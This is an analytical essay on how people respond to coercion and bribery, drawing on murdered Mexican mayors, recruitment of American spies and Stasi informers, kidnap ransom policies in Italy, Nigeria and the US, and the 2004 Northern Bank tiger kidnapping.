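Carlos Manzo, the mayor of Uruapan, a city of 300,000 in the Mexican state of Michoacán, publicly demanded tougher action against the cartels. A month before his death, according to the Los Angeles Times, he said, "I don't want to be just another murdered mayor." On 1 November 2025 a gunman shot him seven times at a public Day of the Dead celebration. He had municipal police and 14 National Guard members protecting him, according to Straight Arrow News' *Mexican mayor killed after urging for tougher cartel stance*.

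Prosecutors think the Jalisco New Generation Cartel killed Carlos Manzo in reprisal for acting against it. *Caso Carlos Manzo* (ejecentral, 2026) explains that one possible trigger was the arrest, about two months earlier, of a man prosecutors describe as the cartel's local boss. The cartel could have had this motive without first offering Manzo a bribe. His death shows how dangerous it can be to defy a cartel, but it is less certain that he ever had to choose between a bribe and death.

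*A un año del caso Carlos Manzo* (Cuiriz, 2026) reports that prosecutors had detained 34 people by the first anniversary of Manzo's murder. Zócalo's *Cronología de una tragedia* (2026) reports that they included police officers, officials and people close to Manzo. In October 2026 the authorities detained the city's welfare secretary on suspicion of helping to cover up the murder. These are accusations, and courts may reject some of them. But if even a few are true, the cartel could find help among the people around Manzo and did not need him to give way.

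President Sheinbaum rejected calls to answer the murder with another war on drugs, saying that the last one hadn't worked. About a week later, her government announced that it would send more forces to Michoacán (Hairsine 2025, *Mexico to boost defense in Michoacan after mayor's killing*). On Lessing's account, the number of soldiers matters less than whether cartels can expect gentler treatment for leaving mayors alone.

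Fourteen Mexican mayors were killed between October 2024, when Sheinbaum took office, and 24 July 2026 (Rodríguez, 2026, *Mexico has seen 14 mayors killed since Sheinbaum took office*). Mexico has nearly 2,500 municipalities, so this is about 0.3% of mayors a year, or roughly 1% over a three-year term. The newspaper El Universal counted at least 33 attacks on political figures in five states from January to early July 2026. These attacks killed 28 people, including relatives and bystanders (Cuarto Poder, 2026, *Crece violencia hacia políticos y aspirantes*).

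Murder counts leave out almost all the officials who gave way. A mayor who quietly gives a cartel the contracts it wants stays alive and out of the newspapers. Even if all 14 murdered mayors had refused a demand, their deaths would be consistent with different refusal rates. If cartels had threatened 100 mayors and killed everyone who refused, the refusal rate would be 14%. If they had threatened 1,000 and killed one in 20 of those who refused, 280 would have refused, or 28%.

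The most recent of the 14 was Valentín Lavín Romero, the mayor of Temoac, a town south of Mexico City. He had survived an armed attack in January 2026, stayed in office, and talked of running for the state legislature. In July gunmen killed him inside the town hall.

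## Spies recruited by money, loyalty or blackmail

Espionage records mostly leave out the people who refused, which is the opposite of the gap in counts of murdered mayors. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the US Defense Department, covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or closely related offences between 1947 and 2015.

### What moved 209 American spies

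The study includes people who were convicted, people who defected or died before trial, and people who pleaded guilty to a lesser offense, as long as there was clear evidence that they had passed on protected information or meant to. Coders used newspapers, biographies and other public sources to list each person's motives and judge which was strongest. They did not interview the spies, and Herbig calls the ranking subjective. The table shows how many people had each sole or main motive, grouped by when they began spying.

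| Sole or main motive | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 |

"Divided loyalties" means putting another country or cause ahead of the United States. "Ingratiation" means spying to please someone, such as a lover or a friend.

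Money was the most common motive in every period, but its share rose from 44% to 63% in the 1980s and then fell to 37%. Part of the fall probably comes from a change in who counts as a spy. The latest group includes more people charged with leaking, violating export controls or working for a foreign government without registering, and people who leak to journalists usually don't do it for money.

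We can't learn how well people refuse from most of the 209 spies, because nobody had to persuade them. In the latest period, about 60% volunteered, often by contacting a foreign embassy. Across all three periods, friends or relatives recruited 30 people and foreign intelligence services recruited 57. Those 57 are the closest match to a guard who gives in to an outsider.

In the latest group, 34 of the 50 spies whose payments are known (68%) received no payment. The share among all 67 spies could be anywhere from 51% to 76%. Many of the unpaid spies wanted money. Over the whole study, the authorities caught about half of the unpaid spies before they could hand anything over. Another quarter acted out of loyalty to a country or cause and did not ask for payment.

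Payments are known for 172 of the spies, and only four of them, all of whom began spying before 1990, received $1 million or more. One was Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to get $50,000 for his debts and later said the money had mattered because it showed he was not a failure. With so few large payments, the study can't show how many people would refuse a fortune. Foreign services may seldom have needed to offer one, since they could look for people who would take less, as Montesinos did with Peru's congressmen.

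### Why blackmail is rare among known spies

Coercion was the main motive for five people, all of whom began spying before 1980. It played at least a minor part for seven people who began in that period and for two in each of the later periods.

Herbig gives two reasons for the decline. Until the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, communist governments could threaten the relatives of people in the West. Recruiters could also threaten to expose someone as gay, but that threat became less frightening as American law and attitudes changed. The second reason suggests that employers can weaken blackmail by no longer punishing people for the secret.

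The timing doesn't fit very well, though, because the Wall stood for almost all of the 1980s, and nobody who began spying in that decade did so mainly because of coercion. A better explanation for that decade may be the surge of young servicemen who tried to sell secrets on their own initiative.

The sample is also small, since foreign services recruited only 31 of the people who began spying after 1979. If they had blackmailed one recruit in 20, a group of 31 would still contain no blackmail cases about one time in five (0.95^31).

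Even if very few spies are now recruited by blackmail, it may work well when recruiters try it. Suppose they offer money to 1,000 people, of whom 50 accept, and blackmail ten people, of whom five give in. Money would then account for 91% of the spies, although blackmail had ten times the success rate. The study would include only the 55 who gave in. It would leave out the 955 who refused and the kind of pressure each of them faced.

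Recruiters have good reasons to avoid blackmail. Someone facing blackmail has a strong reason to tell a security officer, while someone who turns down a friendly offer may just let the matter drop. The officer can then arrest the recruiter or use the target to pass on false information. A coerced spy may also do as little as possible. Recruiters' reluctance is some evidence that they expect blackmail to go badly, but it could go badly after the target has given in, so their reluctance is weak evidence about how often targets refuse.

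The coding may also hide some coercion. A spy who starts for money and continues because he fears exposure would probably appear under money, even though his handler could use the first payment to blackmail him, as Montesinos could use his recordings. But a spy on trial has an obvious reason to say that someone forced him. If many had done so convincingly, the coders would have found more than four cases after 1979 in which coercion played any part.

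### People who refused the Stasi

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, kept files on people it wanted as informers, including some who refused. One of its senior officers, Manfred Hempel, wrote a dissertation at the Stasi's own college on why people agreed. According to the Stasi archive's notes to the dissertation, there were about 189,000 informers in 1989, or one for every 89 citizens, and about 620,000 in total between 1950 and 1989, not counting people who refused.

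Hempel also studied a group of people who had refused or had broken off contact.

| | Agreed | Refused or broke off |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the ruling party | 45.2% | 22.5% |
| Member of no party | 36.7% | 65.0% |
| Supported the state in public | 45.1% | 12.5% |
| Loyal in public | 47.5% | 70.0% |
| Negative in public | 7.4% | 17.5% |

The percentages in the last column are all multiples of 2.5, so this group probably had only about 40 people. The Stasi itself judged most of them to be loyal citizens, so people did not have to oppose the state to refuse to inform for it.

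These figures suggest how much the refusal rate could vary between people, but they don't give the rate itself, because Hempel chose the two groups in different ways and their sizes can't be compared. If 30% of everyone approached had refused or broken off, and both groups were typical, the rate would be about 18% among party members and 43% among people in no party. The 30% is invented, and a different figure would change both rates.

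According to Hempel's figures, officers had used compromising material to recruit only 2.5% of the informers in the study, but 45% said that pressure or fear was at least part of their reason for agreeing. One said he had agreed in order to avoid difficulties. Another had said yes without thinking, out of fear of what might follow. An officer from a feared organisation may not need to make a threat, because the person being recruited will imagine one.

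Both percentages are probably too low. Stasi guidelines from 1958 allowed recruitment through compromising material only when nothing else was available, so officers had a reason to record a more respectable method. A separate Stasi study of informers in the district of Karl-Marx-Stadt in 1968 put the share at 7.7%. The 45% were answering questions from the organisation they feared, so they had a reason not to be frank.

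The Stasi had practical objections to coercion. Hempel warned that fear and pressure do not usually produce lasting compliance. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, an internal report noted that some people had fled to West Germany soon after officers approached them, and attributed this to the use of compromising material to corner them. People could refuse by leaving the country until the Berlin Wall largely closed off that option in 1961.

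Two women gave in when the Stasi threatened to prosecute them unless they became informers, but one stopped informing much sooner than the other. Officers held a disabled translator, cover name "Sonnenblume", overnight in late 1979 because she had carried messages for someone trying to escape, and in the morning she signed an agreement to inform. She found the courage to stop just over a year later, when a new officer took over her case. The other woman, "Stephana", signed in 1985 after a similar interrogation and informed until the Stasi collapsed in 1989.

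Others who signed gave the Stasi less than it wanted. In 1971 its minister, Erich Mielke, complained that in some units almost 10% of informers showed signs of dishonesty, unreliability, broken secrecy or refusal.

### What happened to people who declined

Some people refused the Stasi easily. When officers tried to recruit Martin Schubert, he insisted that his wife join the meeting and told them that he could never keep a secret. His wife agreed, and the officers left and did not come back. An informer is useless once others know about him, so anyone who was clearly going to talk had a good defence. Another man refused by saying that he was not the type to inform on people.

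But Schubert was afraid for a long time afterwards that something would happen. Refusing was not always safe, and nobody could know beforehand whether it would be. After an engineer in East Berlin declined in the 1950s, officers threatened to end his studies. According to the encyclopedia article *Informal collaborators (East Germany)*, people who had clearly refused could face heavy pressure again over the following years, and informers who tried to leave often found their job prospects ruined. As with the Colombian mayors, the fear of reprisals probably mattered more than how often they happened.

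Stasi training material shows that officers tried to stop a candidate from guessing the purpose of the first meeting, because they thought he might use the time beforehand to plan a way out or tell somebody. Most candidates they summoned in writing thought they had an appointment with the ordinary police. If the officers were right, people refuse more often when they expect the approach and have someone to talk to about it.

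The people in the files are not representative of people under pressure, because officers screened candidates, sometimes for years, and picked those they thought would be useful and willing. This should make refusals rarer than among randomly chosen citizens. The requests also varied a lot. A check of the informer totals by BStU, the agency that kept the files, shows that some informers only lent the Stasi a flat, an address or a telephone. A person might agree to that and still refuse to report on a friend.

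The Stasi files have the least evidence on spies in the narrow sense, because the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch destroyed much of its material in 1990. The East Germans in the other files mostly had not promised anyone that they would refuse, and those who said no still had to live under the same secret police. An American official who turns down a foreign recruiter can go to an employer who wants to protect him. I therefore expect the official to refuse more often, but I can't tell from either set of records how much more often.

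### How Tai Shen Kuo recruited Gregg Bergersen

Gregg Bergersen analysed weapons policy for the Pentagon agency that oversees sales of military equipment to other countries. He was 51, supported a wife and child, and hoped to leave for a well-paid job with a defence company, according to the Taipei Times (2008). He had a Top Secret clearance and would have known that he must not give secrets to China.

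Tai Shen Kuo, a furniture importer from New Orleans who secretly worked for a Chinese intelligence officer, met Bergersen at a party in 2006. According to Herbig, Kuo told Bergersen that he was setting up a defence consulting firm in Taiwan and would need partners. He took Bergersen to restaurants and paid for trips to Las Vegas and his gambling there. Kuo then asked to see some reports from Bergersen's office that were already public, later asked for restricted documents, and eventually asked for classified ones.

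Bergersen believed the information was going to Taiwan. Recruiters call it a false flag when a spy is wrong about whom he is working for. Kuo put a bundle of folded banknotes into Bergersen's shirt pocket in a hire car that the FBI had fitted with a hidden camera. Bergersen said he was worried that he would go to jail if anyone found out he had shared the report. Kuo promised that he would only take notes, then carried the report into a restaurant and copied out long passages while Bergersen waited in the car. The material Bergersen passed on included secret plans for five years of arms sales to Taiwan.

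Suppose we score requests by how bad they seem to an official, and he refuses any that score more than three points above what he has already done for the same person. Handing over a secret document scores ten. If a stranger asks for the document on the first day, the official refuses. If a friend asks for things that score three, six, nine and then ten, he agrees to each one, because his limit is still three points but he measures it from the last thing he did.

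Kuo's method also changed both *c* and *p* in the bribery model from the previous section, in which an official gives way when the bribe is at least *c* − *p*. The cost of doing the favour, *c*, was lower because Bergersen thought he was helping a friendly government and a friend who had been generous to him. The punishment for refusing, *p*, was close to zero at the first dinner. By the time of the car journey, he might have lost the friendship and the job in Taiwan by refusing, and Kuo knew enough to send him to prison. Kuo did not have to mention prison, since Bergersen had raised it himself.

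Nobody knows whether Bergersen would have turned down a single large offer. His nervousness in the car, after at least a year of friendship with Kuo, suggests that he would have found it much harder to say yes to a stranger who openly worked for China. But Herbig judges that he acted mainly for money, though Bergersen denied this, and he might have accepted a large enough sum. Kuo evidently thought the slow approach was more likely to work.

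Kuo had already used this method on James Fondren, a retired air force officer. He paid Fondren $800 to $1,500 for each of a series of "opinion papers", and kept paying after Fondren went back to work for the Pentagon and regained his clearance. Some of the later papers contained classified information. Because Fondren was writing papers for a client, he never had to hand over a document and call it espionage.

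The FBI arrested Kuo and Bergersen in February 2008. The Department of Justice dated Bergersen's crimes from March 2007, so the illegal part lasted less than a year. Bergersen received a sentence of 57 months, and Kuo received 188 months, which a court cut to five years after he helped convict Fondren.

Other recruiters have worked the same way. The Department of Justice describes a "progressive recruitment process" in the case of an FBI technician named Chun, who carried out tasks for Chinese contacts. The Stasi asked an environmentalist with the cover name "Rolf" whether he had seen anything suspicious near a Soviet training ground. He mentioned some cars, and the officers told him that this was exactly the kind of information they needed. Later, they asked him to report on his acquaintances. Rolf then confessed to one of these acquaintances, a campaigner named Michael Beleites, and the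 two met secretly to write reports that made Beleites look harmless.

Recruitments that are cut short are hard to count as either refusals or successes. A US Army officer at the Pentagon told a recruiter named Yeo that his tours in Afghanistan had traumatised him. The Washington Times (2020) reports that the officer then wrote a paper on what the American withdrawal from Afghanistan would mean for China, and that $2,000 went to his wife's bank account. Yeo's Chinese contacts told him to ask next for classified information, but the authorities arrested Yeo first, so the officer, who had taken the money, never had the chance to refuse.

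An official can accept a free dinner or payment for an essay without breaking a promise never to hand over secrets. A rule of reporting the first gift from any new contact would apply while refusing is still easy and the official has nothing to hide from his employer. It would also apply to many innocent dinners, so people may stop following it unless reporting is quick and carries no suspicion.

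### Recruiting someone before they have the job

Recruiters can also target people who have not yet made any promise. Thomas Pauken, an American journalist, pleaded guilty in 2026 to acting as an agent of the Chinese government. Border agents had stopped him in January 2025 as he entered the United States with $3,000 in cash and a sheet of passwords for encrypted messaging apps. NOTUS's *American Journalist Pleads Guilty to Acting as a Chinese Government Agent* reports that he admitted travelling to recruit someone seeking a job in the Trump administration, so that this person could pass information to Chinese intelligence.

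Someone still looking for a job has no secrets to sell and has taken no oath, so he can accept help or money without breaking anyone's trust. By the time he is hired, he already owes something to the person who will ask him to betray his employer. Training for new officials would come too late to prevent this, but an employer could ask applicants about such contacts before hiring them.

Pauken's motives would be hard to classify. The Department of Justice says he gathered intelligence on Americans and reported it to Chinese handlers. His lawyer said he had hoped to promote peaceful relations. People who spy out of divided loyalties often describe themselves as helping, as do some who take money, so it is risky to rely on what they say after their arrest.

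The person Pauken was travelling to see remains unnamed. In a separate case, the Department of Justice alleges that a man named Chen had orders to contact a Navy employee over social media for Chinese intelligence, and that employee is also unnamed. If either of them refused, the refusal is on record only because the FBI was investigating the recruiter.

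## Families asked to pay ransoms

Unlike spies, who break a promise to their employer when they sell secrets, parents who pay a kidnapper usually break no promise, because nobody had asked them to make one. Governments have tried to refuse on their behalf by freezing families' money, threatening them with prison, or declaring that the state will never pay. The refusal rates for families therefore describe people who had not promised to refuse and who knew that somebody they loved would suffer if they refused.

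### Italy's law against paying

In *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta*, Barbieri and Mete (2021) counted 688 kidnappings for ransom in Italy between 1968 and 2012. They attribute about two-thirds of those they could classify to the ’Ndrangheta, the mafia of Calabria in the far south. Its gangs often seized people in the north and hid them in Calabria's Aspromonte mountains, over a thousand kilometres away.

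In March 1991, Italy's Law 82 made it compulsory to freeze the assets of a kidnap victim and their close family. Until then, individual magistrates had decided whether to do so. The law also restricted insurance against kidnapping. Schelling describes a man who makes himself useless to extortionists by having his own assets impounded. The Italian state did much the same to families who had not asked for it. Friends and business partners could still lend the family money despite the freeze.

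Kidnappings fell from 46 a year between 1974 and 1984 (511 in total) to about ten a year between 1985 and 1994 (102 in total), so the law can't have started the decline. Barbieri and Mete call the law a weak explanation and give more weight to politics and policing. Kidnappings had become an embarrassment on national television, and politicians feared losing votes over them. Parliament took away prison privileges from kidnappers who would not cooperate. At Luino, in the north, armed officers killed all four members of a gang before they could carry out a planned kidnapping. Some gangs also found the drug trade safer and more profitable.

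The dates don't fully settle what freezing assets achieved, though. Some magistrates were already freezing assets in the 1980s, so this may have contributed to the fall in kidnappings before 1991. Kidnapping almost disappeared after 1994, and the compulsory freeze could have contributed to that too. Vannini, Detotto and Mccannon conclude in their encyclopedia entry *Ransom Kidnapping* that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping rarer. Freezing assets probably helped in Italy, but we can't tell how much from these counts.

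The best figures on how often Italians paid come from Sardinia. *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012) covers 134 people who survived kidnappings there between 1960 and 2010. Kidnappers received a ransom for 75% of them. The study leaves out 28 victims who died. Kidnappers went unpaid in 38% of all 162 cases if nobody paid for those 28, or 21% if somebody paid for every one. Even 21% could be too high as a refusal rate, because some victims escaped or were freed by police before their families had finished negotiating.

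### Cesare Casella and Giuseppe Soffiantini

Kidnappers seized Cesare Casella in the northern city of Pavia in January 1988 and took him to Aspromonte. They first demanded eight billion lire, worth about €8 million in 2021, then lowered the demand to one billion. The family's representative paid it in August. The kidnappers kept Casella, told the family to treat the money as a first instalment, and asked for two billion more. By June 1989 they wanted five billion.

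Vincenzo Calia, the magistrate in charge, froze the relatives' bank accounts, although no law yet required it. Casella's mother, Angela Montagna, travelled to Calabria to ask other mothers for help. Italian and foreign newspapers printed a photograph of her in chains in the main square of Locri, a town near where the kidnappers were thought to be hiding her son. Some leading politicians, who favoured a hard line, accused the family of making the case harder to resolve.

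A specialist police unit thought an armed operation in the mountains would be unwise and suggested paying the second instalment. Calia found a unit of the Carabinieri, Italy's military police, that was willing to attack instead. On Christmas Eve 1989, its officers swapped the ransom car for an identical armoured one, with one officer driving and another hidden in the boot. They wounded and captured one of the kidnappers, who then sent messages from prison to keep Casella alive. On 30 January 1990, after 743 days as a hostage, Casella freed himself from the stake he was tied to and reached a house.

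By paying, the family showed the kidnappers that it could raise a billion lire and would hand it over before getting Casella back. This gave the kidnappers a reason to ask again, much as interrogators in Hanoi used each concession to get the next one. Nobody knows what the kidnappers would have done if the family had paid nothing. They might have released him sooner or killed him.

The kidnappers of Giuseppe Soffiantini, a businessman, got a ransom even though Italian law required his family's assets to be frozen. They held him for 237 days, cut off part of both his ears, and demanded ten billion lire (£3.4 million). They collected five billion before releasing him in 1998, according to The Independent's *Hostage freed*. His release reopened the argument over whether the law made sense.

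The Italian state may itself have paid kidnappers. Barbieri and Mete believe that officials used secret funds and intermediaries to free some hostages, and that these contacts continued after 1991, while government spokespeople were announcing that such contacts were prohibited. They found no documents that prove this and do not expect any to appear. If they are right, the government broke its own rule, at least when letting a well-known hostage die would have damaged it politically.

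### How the freeze affected hostages

A ransom ban might reduce the number of kidnappings and still make each one worse for the hostage. Detotto and colleagues model a kidnapper who decides each day whether to accept the family's current offer or wait for a better one. Suppose the offer starts at 500 million lire and rises by 10 million a day as relatives sell property. Each day the kidnapper has a 1% chance of losing the hostage to escape, death or the police, and he spends 1 million on guarding him. Leaving out the punishment he expects, he gains by waiting another day as long as

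0.99 × (*R* + 10) − 1 > *R*,

where *R* is the current offer in millions. He waits 39 days, until the offer reaches 890 million. If a freeze halves the daily rise to 5 million, waiting never pays, and he takes the 500 million on the first day.

The Sardinian data fit this model in some ways. Managers and entrepreneurs, whose money was tied up in businesses, spent longer in captivity than professionals such as doctors and accountants. After 1991, kidnappings split into two kinds. Some ended within days, before the authorities could freeze any assets, and others lasted about 200 days on average, perhaps because families had to borrow in secret from friends. In an extreme version of the short kind, kidnappers drive the victim to a cash machine and finish within hours.

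This split is weak evidence about the law, because only about 17 of the 134 cases came after the compulsory freeze. After adjusting for a long-term rise in the length of kidnappings, Detotto and colleagues found that a kidnapping was about three times as likely to end on any given day under the law. Without that adjustment, they found almost no effect. They also report that the law made kidnappings of four days or less more common, but their estimate of this effect has 47 zeros after the decimal point.

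Across Italy, 79 of 654 hostages (12%) died. Barbieri and Mete found no marked change in the death rate over time, apart from a brief spike in 1989, so there is little sign that the freeze led kidnappers to kill more of their hostages.

Harsher sentences for kidnapping may have made kidnappers more likely to kill their hostages. Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015), in *Evidence of marginal deterrence*, found that deaths became more common after Italy increased the penalty for kidnapping, and less common after it increased the penalty for murder. Suppose a kidnapper faces 10 years in prison, or 30 if he kills the hostage. Killing a hostage who could identify him then risks 20 extra years. If the sentence for kidnapping alone rises to 25 years, killing the hostage risks only five more. An earlier version of the study, Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2013), in *A Note on Marginal Deterrence*,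 describes the data as Sardinian. Few hostages died on the island, so a handful of unusual cases could have produced much of the pattern.

### Nigeria's 2022 law

In 2021, Nigerian senator Ezenwa Onyewuchi introduced a bill that would have imposed at least 15 years in prison on anyone who paid a ransom, including a victim's family, according to PLAC, a Nigerian organisation that follows legislation. The Senate passed a version in April 2022, and the committee chairman who presented it said it would prohibit ransom payments.

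By then the committee had replaced the short bill with a general law on terrorism. The Nigerian Senate's *Report of the Senate Committee on Judiciary, Human Rights & Legal Matters* (2022) explains that this was partly to keep Nigeria off an international list of countries with weak controls on terrorist finance. The *Terrorism (Prevention and Prohibition) Act, 2022* (2022) punishes hostage-takers with life imprisonment, or with death if someone dies. Its section on hostage-taking does not mention people who pay ransoms.

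Another section makes it punishable by life imprisonment to "willingly" provide money with reasonable grounds to believe that it will finance terrorists. This might cover a family that pays Boko Haram, an Islamist armed group, although a parent could argue that nobody pays a ransom willingly. The section applies less obviously to a family that pays an ordinary criminal gang.

News reports often describe the law as a plain ban. The Conversation's *Why Nigerian kidnap law banning families from paying ransoms may do more harm than good* says families face up to 15 years in prison. But Legalbrief's *Tinubu pulls the plug on ransom payments* says only that President Buhari "tried to criminalise" the payments. Many families probably thought paying was a crime, whatever a court would have decided.

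In a national survey of Nigeria covering May 2023 to April 2024, 65% of households that had experienced a kidnapping said they had paid a ransom, according to News Agency of Nigeria's *Kidnapping incidence estimated at 2.2m cases*. The average payment was 2.7 million naira, or roughly $2,000 at 2026 exchange rates.

If these answers were accurate, at most 35% of the households refused, and the true rate was probably lower. If 15 of every 100 affected households never received a demand, perhaps because the victim escaped, then 20 of the remaining 85 refused, or 24%. Some households may have hidden a payment from government interviewers because they thought it was illegal. Others may have failed to pay only because they could not raise the money.

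The survey's totals are harder to trust than its percentages. It estimated 2.2 million kidnappings in a year. If families had paid the average ransom in 65% of them, Nigerians would have paid 3.9 trillion naira, but the reported total was 2.2 trillion. Households that suffered several kidnappings could explain part of the difference. OCCRP's *Surge in Nigeria* (2024) reports that SBM Intelligence, a Nigerian consultancy, counted only 7,568 people abducted in a year at around the same time. SBM relies on news reports, interviews and other public information, so it misses families who keep quiet. The survey may overcount, because when a crime is rare, a few people who misremember its date can greatly inflate a national estimate.

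SBM's later figures show a large change in the amount paid, from N2.57 billion in one year (allAfrica, *Nigerians Paid N2.57bn in Ransoms in One Year As Kidnappers Abduct 4,722*) to N7.78 billion (Nairametrics, *Nigerians pay N7.78 billion ransom as kidnappings surge 66%*, 2026).

| Twelve months to | People abducted | Naira demanded | Naira paid | Share of demand paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 4,722 | 48 billion | 2.57 billion | 5% |
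| June 2026 | 7,825 | 22.86 billion | 7.78 billion | 34% |

The last column shows how much of the first demand was paid, not the share of families who paid. Kidnappers often start with a sum they don't expect to get, so a family that hands over everything it owns may have met only 5% of the first demand. The Casella family gave in, but the billion lire it paid was only 12.5% of the first demand.

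Two mass kidnappings attributed to Boko Haram accounted for almost 90% of the ransom money in the second year, according to Africanews (2026), so the rise from 5% to 34% does not mean that families had become more willing to pay. One kidnapping was of more than 400 people in Borno state, and the other was of about 300 pupils and staff at a Catholic school. All the other kidnappings brought in about 0.8 billion naira, roughly a third of the previous year's total. The two large ransoms come to about 10 million naira per hostage, several times the average payment in the survey, so it is doubtful that the families raised the money alone.

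President Tinubu announced in 2024 that Nigeria would "no longer" pay ransoms, which suggests that it had been paying them. If public money helped pay either of the large ransoms, the government broke its promise within about two years.

### American hostages

The United States government follows a no-concessions policy itself but has gradually stopped pressing families to follow it. An American official made the main argument for the policy in a 2012 speech at Chatham House, a research institute in London. The official estimated that terrorist groups had collected about $120 million in ransoms over eight years and called kidnapping the most significant terrorist financing threat.

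Two years later, Islamic State beheaded the American journalist James Foley. His mother, Diane Foley, said that officials had warned the family that it could face prosecution for paying a ransom. In June 2015 President Obama kept the rule against government concessions, but the Justice Department indicated that it would not prosecute relatives for paying. Officials could now communicate with captors and support families who were negotiating. Obama said that the government had never prosecuted a hostage's family for paying.

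Foley's captors had held him with 22 other hostages. Most of those from continental Europe were released, many after ransoms were paid, while all four Americans died. Denmark's government also refuses to pay ransoms and kept to that policy, but the family of Daniel Rye, a Danish photographer in the group, raised and paid about €2 million to free him.

*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (Mellon, Bergen and Sterman, 2017) found that 81% of European Union hostages held by jihadist groups were freed, compared with 25% of Americans. Ransoms probably explain part of this difference. But Islamic State had other reasons to kill Americans. Their deaths brought it more publicity, and their government was bombing it.

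Mellon and colleagues found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were kidnapped. Jenkins, who described similar findings from the 1970s, also doubts that the policy deters much. But Brandt, George and Sandler estimate that successful negotiations led to far more kidnappings. In an earlier study, which Detotto and colleagues cite, Brandt and Sandler estimated that each concession led to two or three more abductions.

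Both sides could be right if kidnappers can't easily choose their victims by nationality. Suppose a gang seizes Westerners from ten countries in equal numbers, without knowing where they are from. Eight of the countries pay $3 million per hostage and two refuse, so the gang expects an average of $2.4 million. The two refusals have lowered this average by $600,000, which is probably too little to deter anyone, and citizens of all ten countries are equally likely to be seized. If all ten refused, the gang would earn nothing. A comparison between countries when only two refuse would therefore find that refusing doesn't protect a country's own citizens, even though the other countries' payments encourage kidnappings everywhere.

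For a government that wants as many hostages as possible to come home, whether to pay depends on what happens afterward. Suppose a ransom alone raises a hostage's chance of freedom from 25% to 81%, an assumption that favors paying. Each ransom then frees 0.56 more hostages on average. If it also causes two more kidnappings and nobody pays for those hostages, an average of 1.5 of them will not come home. If somebody pays for them, that average falls to 0.38, but each new payment causes two more kidnappings. After ten rounds, a single ransom would have caused 2,046 kidnappings. Nothing like that has happened, so the estimate of two kidnappings per payment can't apply to every concession indefinitely.

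A government can also try to deter kidnappers without refusing their demands. The Soufan Center's *Citizens for Leverage* (2023), which is about states that detain foreigners as bargaining chips, argues that deterrence must not come at the expense of people already detained. It accepts that governments may have to make concessions and calls for heavier penalties on the hostage-takers in return. This would deter by raising *c*, the cost of an attempt, instead of lowering *p*, the chance that the target gives way. It would probably work better against a state with trade and diplomats to lose than against a gang in the mountains.

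### Refusing on someone else's behalf

A minister who writes a no-concessions policy doesn't usually expect kidnappers to take anyone close to him. He can weigh one hostage against the people kidnappers might seize later, and may sincerely conclude that refusing to pay saves more lives. A family faces the same decision when the hostage is its own child, and the benefit of refusing goes to strangers.

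Governments sometimes refuse even when the hostage is a fellow politician. In 1978 the Italian government would not negotiate with the Red Brigades, a left-wing armed group that had kidnapped Aldo Moro, a former prime minister, and the group killed him. Barbieri and Mete think that Italian parties came under much more pressure to protect hostages' lives after his death. In 1989, Casella's mother showed millions of voters the harm that refusing could do, which gave politicians a personal reason to want her son to survive.

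A family may pay even when it doubts that the kidnappers will keep their word. SBM warns that a ransom doesn't guarantee release, according to The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *4,722 kidnapped, ₦2.57bn paid by Nigerians in 12 months*. But parents who value their daughter's life at ten times the ransom should pay whenever they think paying raises her chance of survival by more than ten percentage points. Many parents would pay for a much smaller improvement, if they could find the money.

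Threatening a family with prison does little to change its decision about whether to pay a ransom. If one payer in 100 is convicted, a 15-year sentence amounts to an expected 55 days in prison. Bamidele Salam, a Nigerian legislator who opposed a bill to prohibit ransom payments, said that a citizen with a kidnapped relative "will do all that is within his capacity to get them freed" (Peoples Gazette, *Bill prohibiting ransom payment ‘needless’; Buhari should curb banditry*, 2022). A family that expects punishment is also more likely to hide the kidnapping from the police, who might otherwise have rescued the hostage. Detotto and colleagues cite Block and Tinsley's argument that ransom bans punish the victim instead of the criminal.

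Freezing a family's money is a more promising way to prevent a ransom payment than threatening the family with prison, because it can stop even parents who are willing to go to prison. But it failed in the Soffiantini case, and it endangers the hostage if the kidnappers don't know or care that the family can't pay.

These figures can't show how well people keep a promise when someone they love is in danger, because the government officials who had made the promise rarely had a relative among the hostages, and the families had promised nothing. Most families were also giving up only money, which they might hope to earn back. A guard might hold out longer than a family because he has given his word and other people depend on him, or he might find that his promise matters very little to him once his own daughter is threatened. When criminals seize a bank manager's family, the manager has both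 a promise to keep and relatives in danger.

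## Bank staff and cryptocurrency holders

In a tiger kidnapping, criminals hold an employee's relatives hostage until the employee robs his own workplace. The gang usually studies the employee first, and the name refers to the way a tiger stalks its prey. Unlike a family raising a ransom, the employee hands over someone else's money, and his employer has often told him in advance what to do. Holders of cryptocurrency face similar violence over their own money, which many of them can send anywhere from a phone.

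### The Northern Bank robbery

One Sunday night in December 2004, men posing as police officers came to the home of Kevin McMullan, a senior executive at Northern Bank in Belfast, and said a relative had died in a car crash. Once inside, they put a gun to his head, tied him up and took his wife to a forest, according to the Associated Press' *$42 Million Bank Robbery in Northern Ireland*. The gang also seized the family of Chris Ward, a 23-year-old colleague. In The Irish Times' *Northern Bank man tells of ordeal*, Ward recalled being told "you and your family are dead" if he didn't cooperate.

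The two men went to work on Monday. The Irish Times reported that Ward carried a sports bag full of £50 and £100 notes out of the bank as a trial run, so the gang could check whether anyone had alerted the police. After the other staff went home, he and McMullan moved boxes of cash for the gang, which got away with £26.5 million.

The vault had two sets of combinations, so nobody could open it alone. An assessment in the Sun Journal suggests that this was why the gang seized two officials. It estimated that the gang had more than a dozen people, with at least four guarding each family. Splitting the combinations made the robbery harder to organise but did not prevent it.

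The bank's owner said afterwards that the staff's safety mattered most, China Daily (2004) reported. Up to 40 employees asked to move to other branches because they feared the gang had their personal details. Ward became a suspect. Prosecutors dropped charges that he had helped to imprison the McMullans, according to Crime+Investigation, and a court acquitted him of the robbery in 2008. An employee who obeys a gang to save his family therefore risks being taken for its accomplice.

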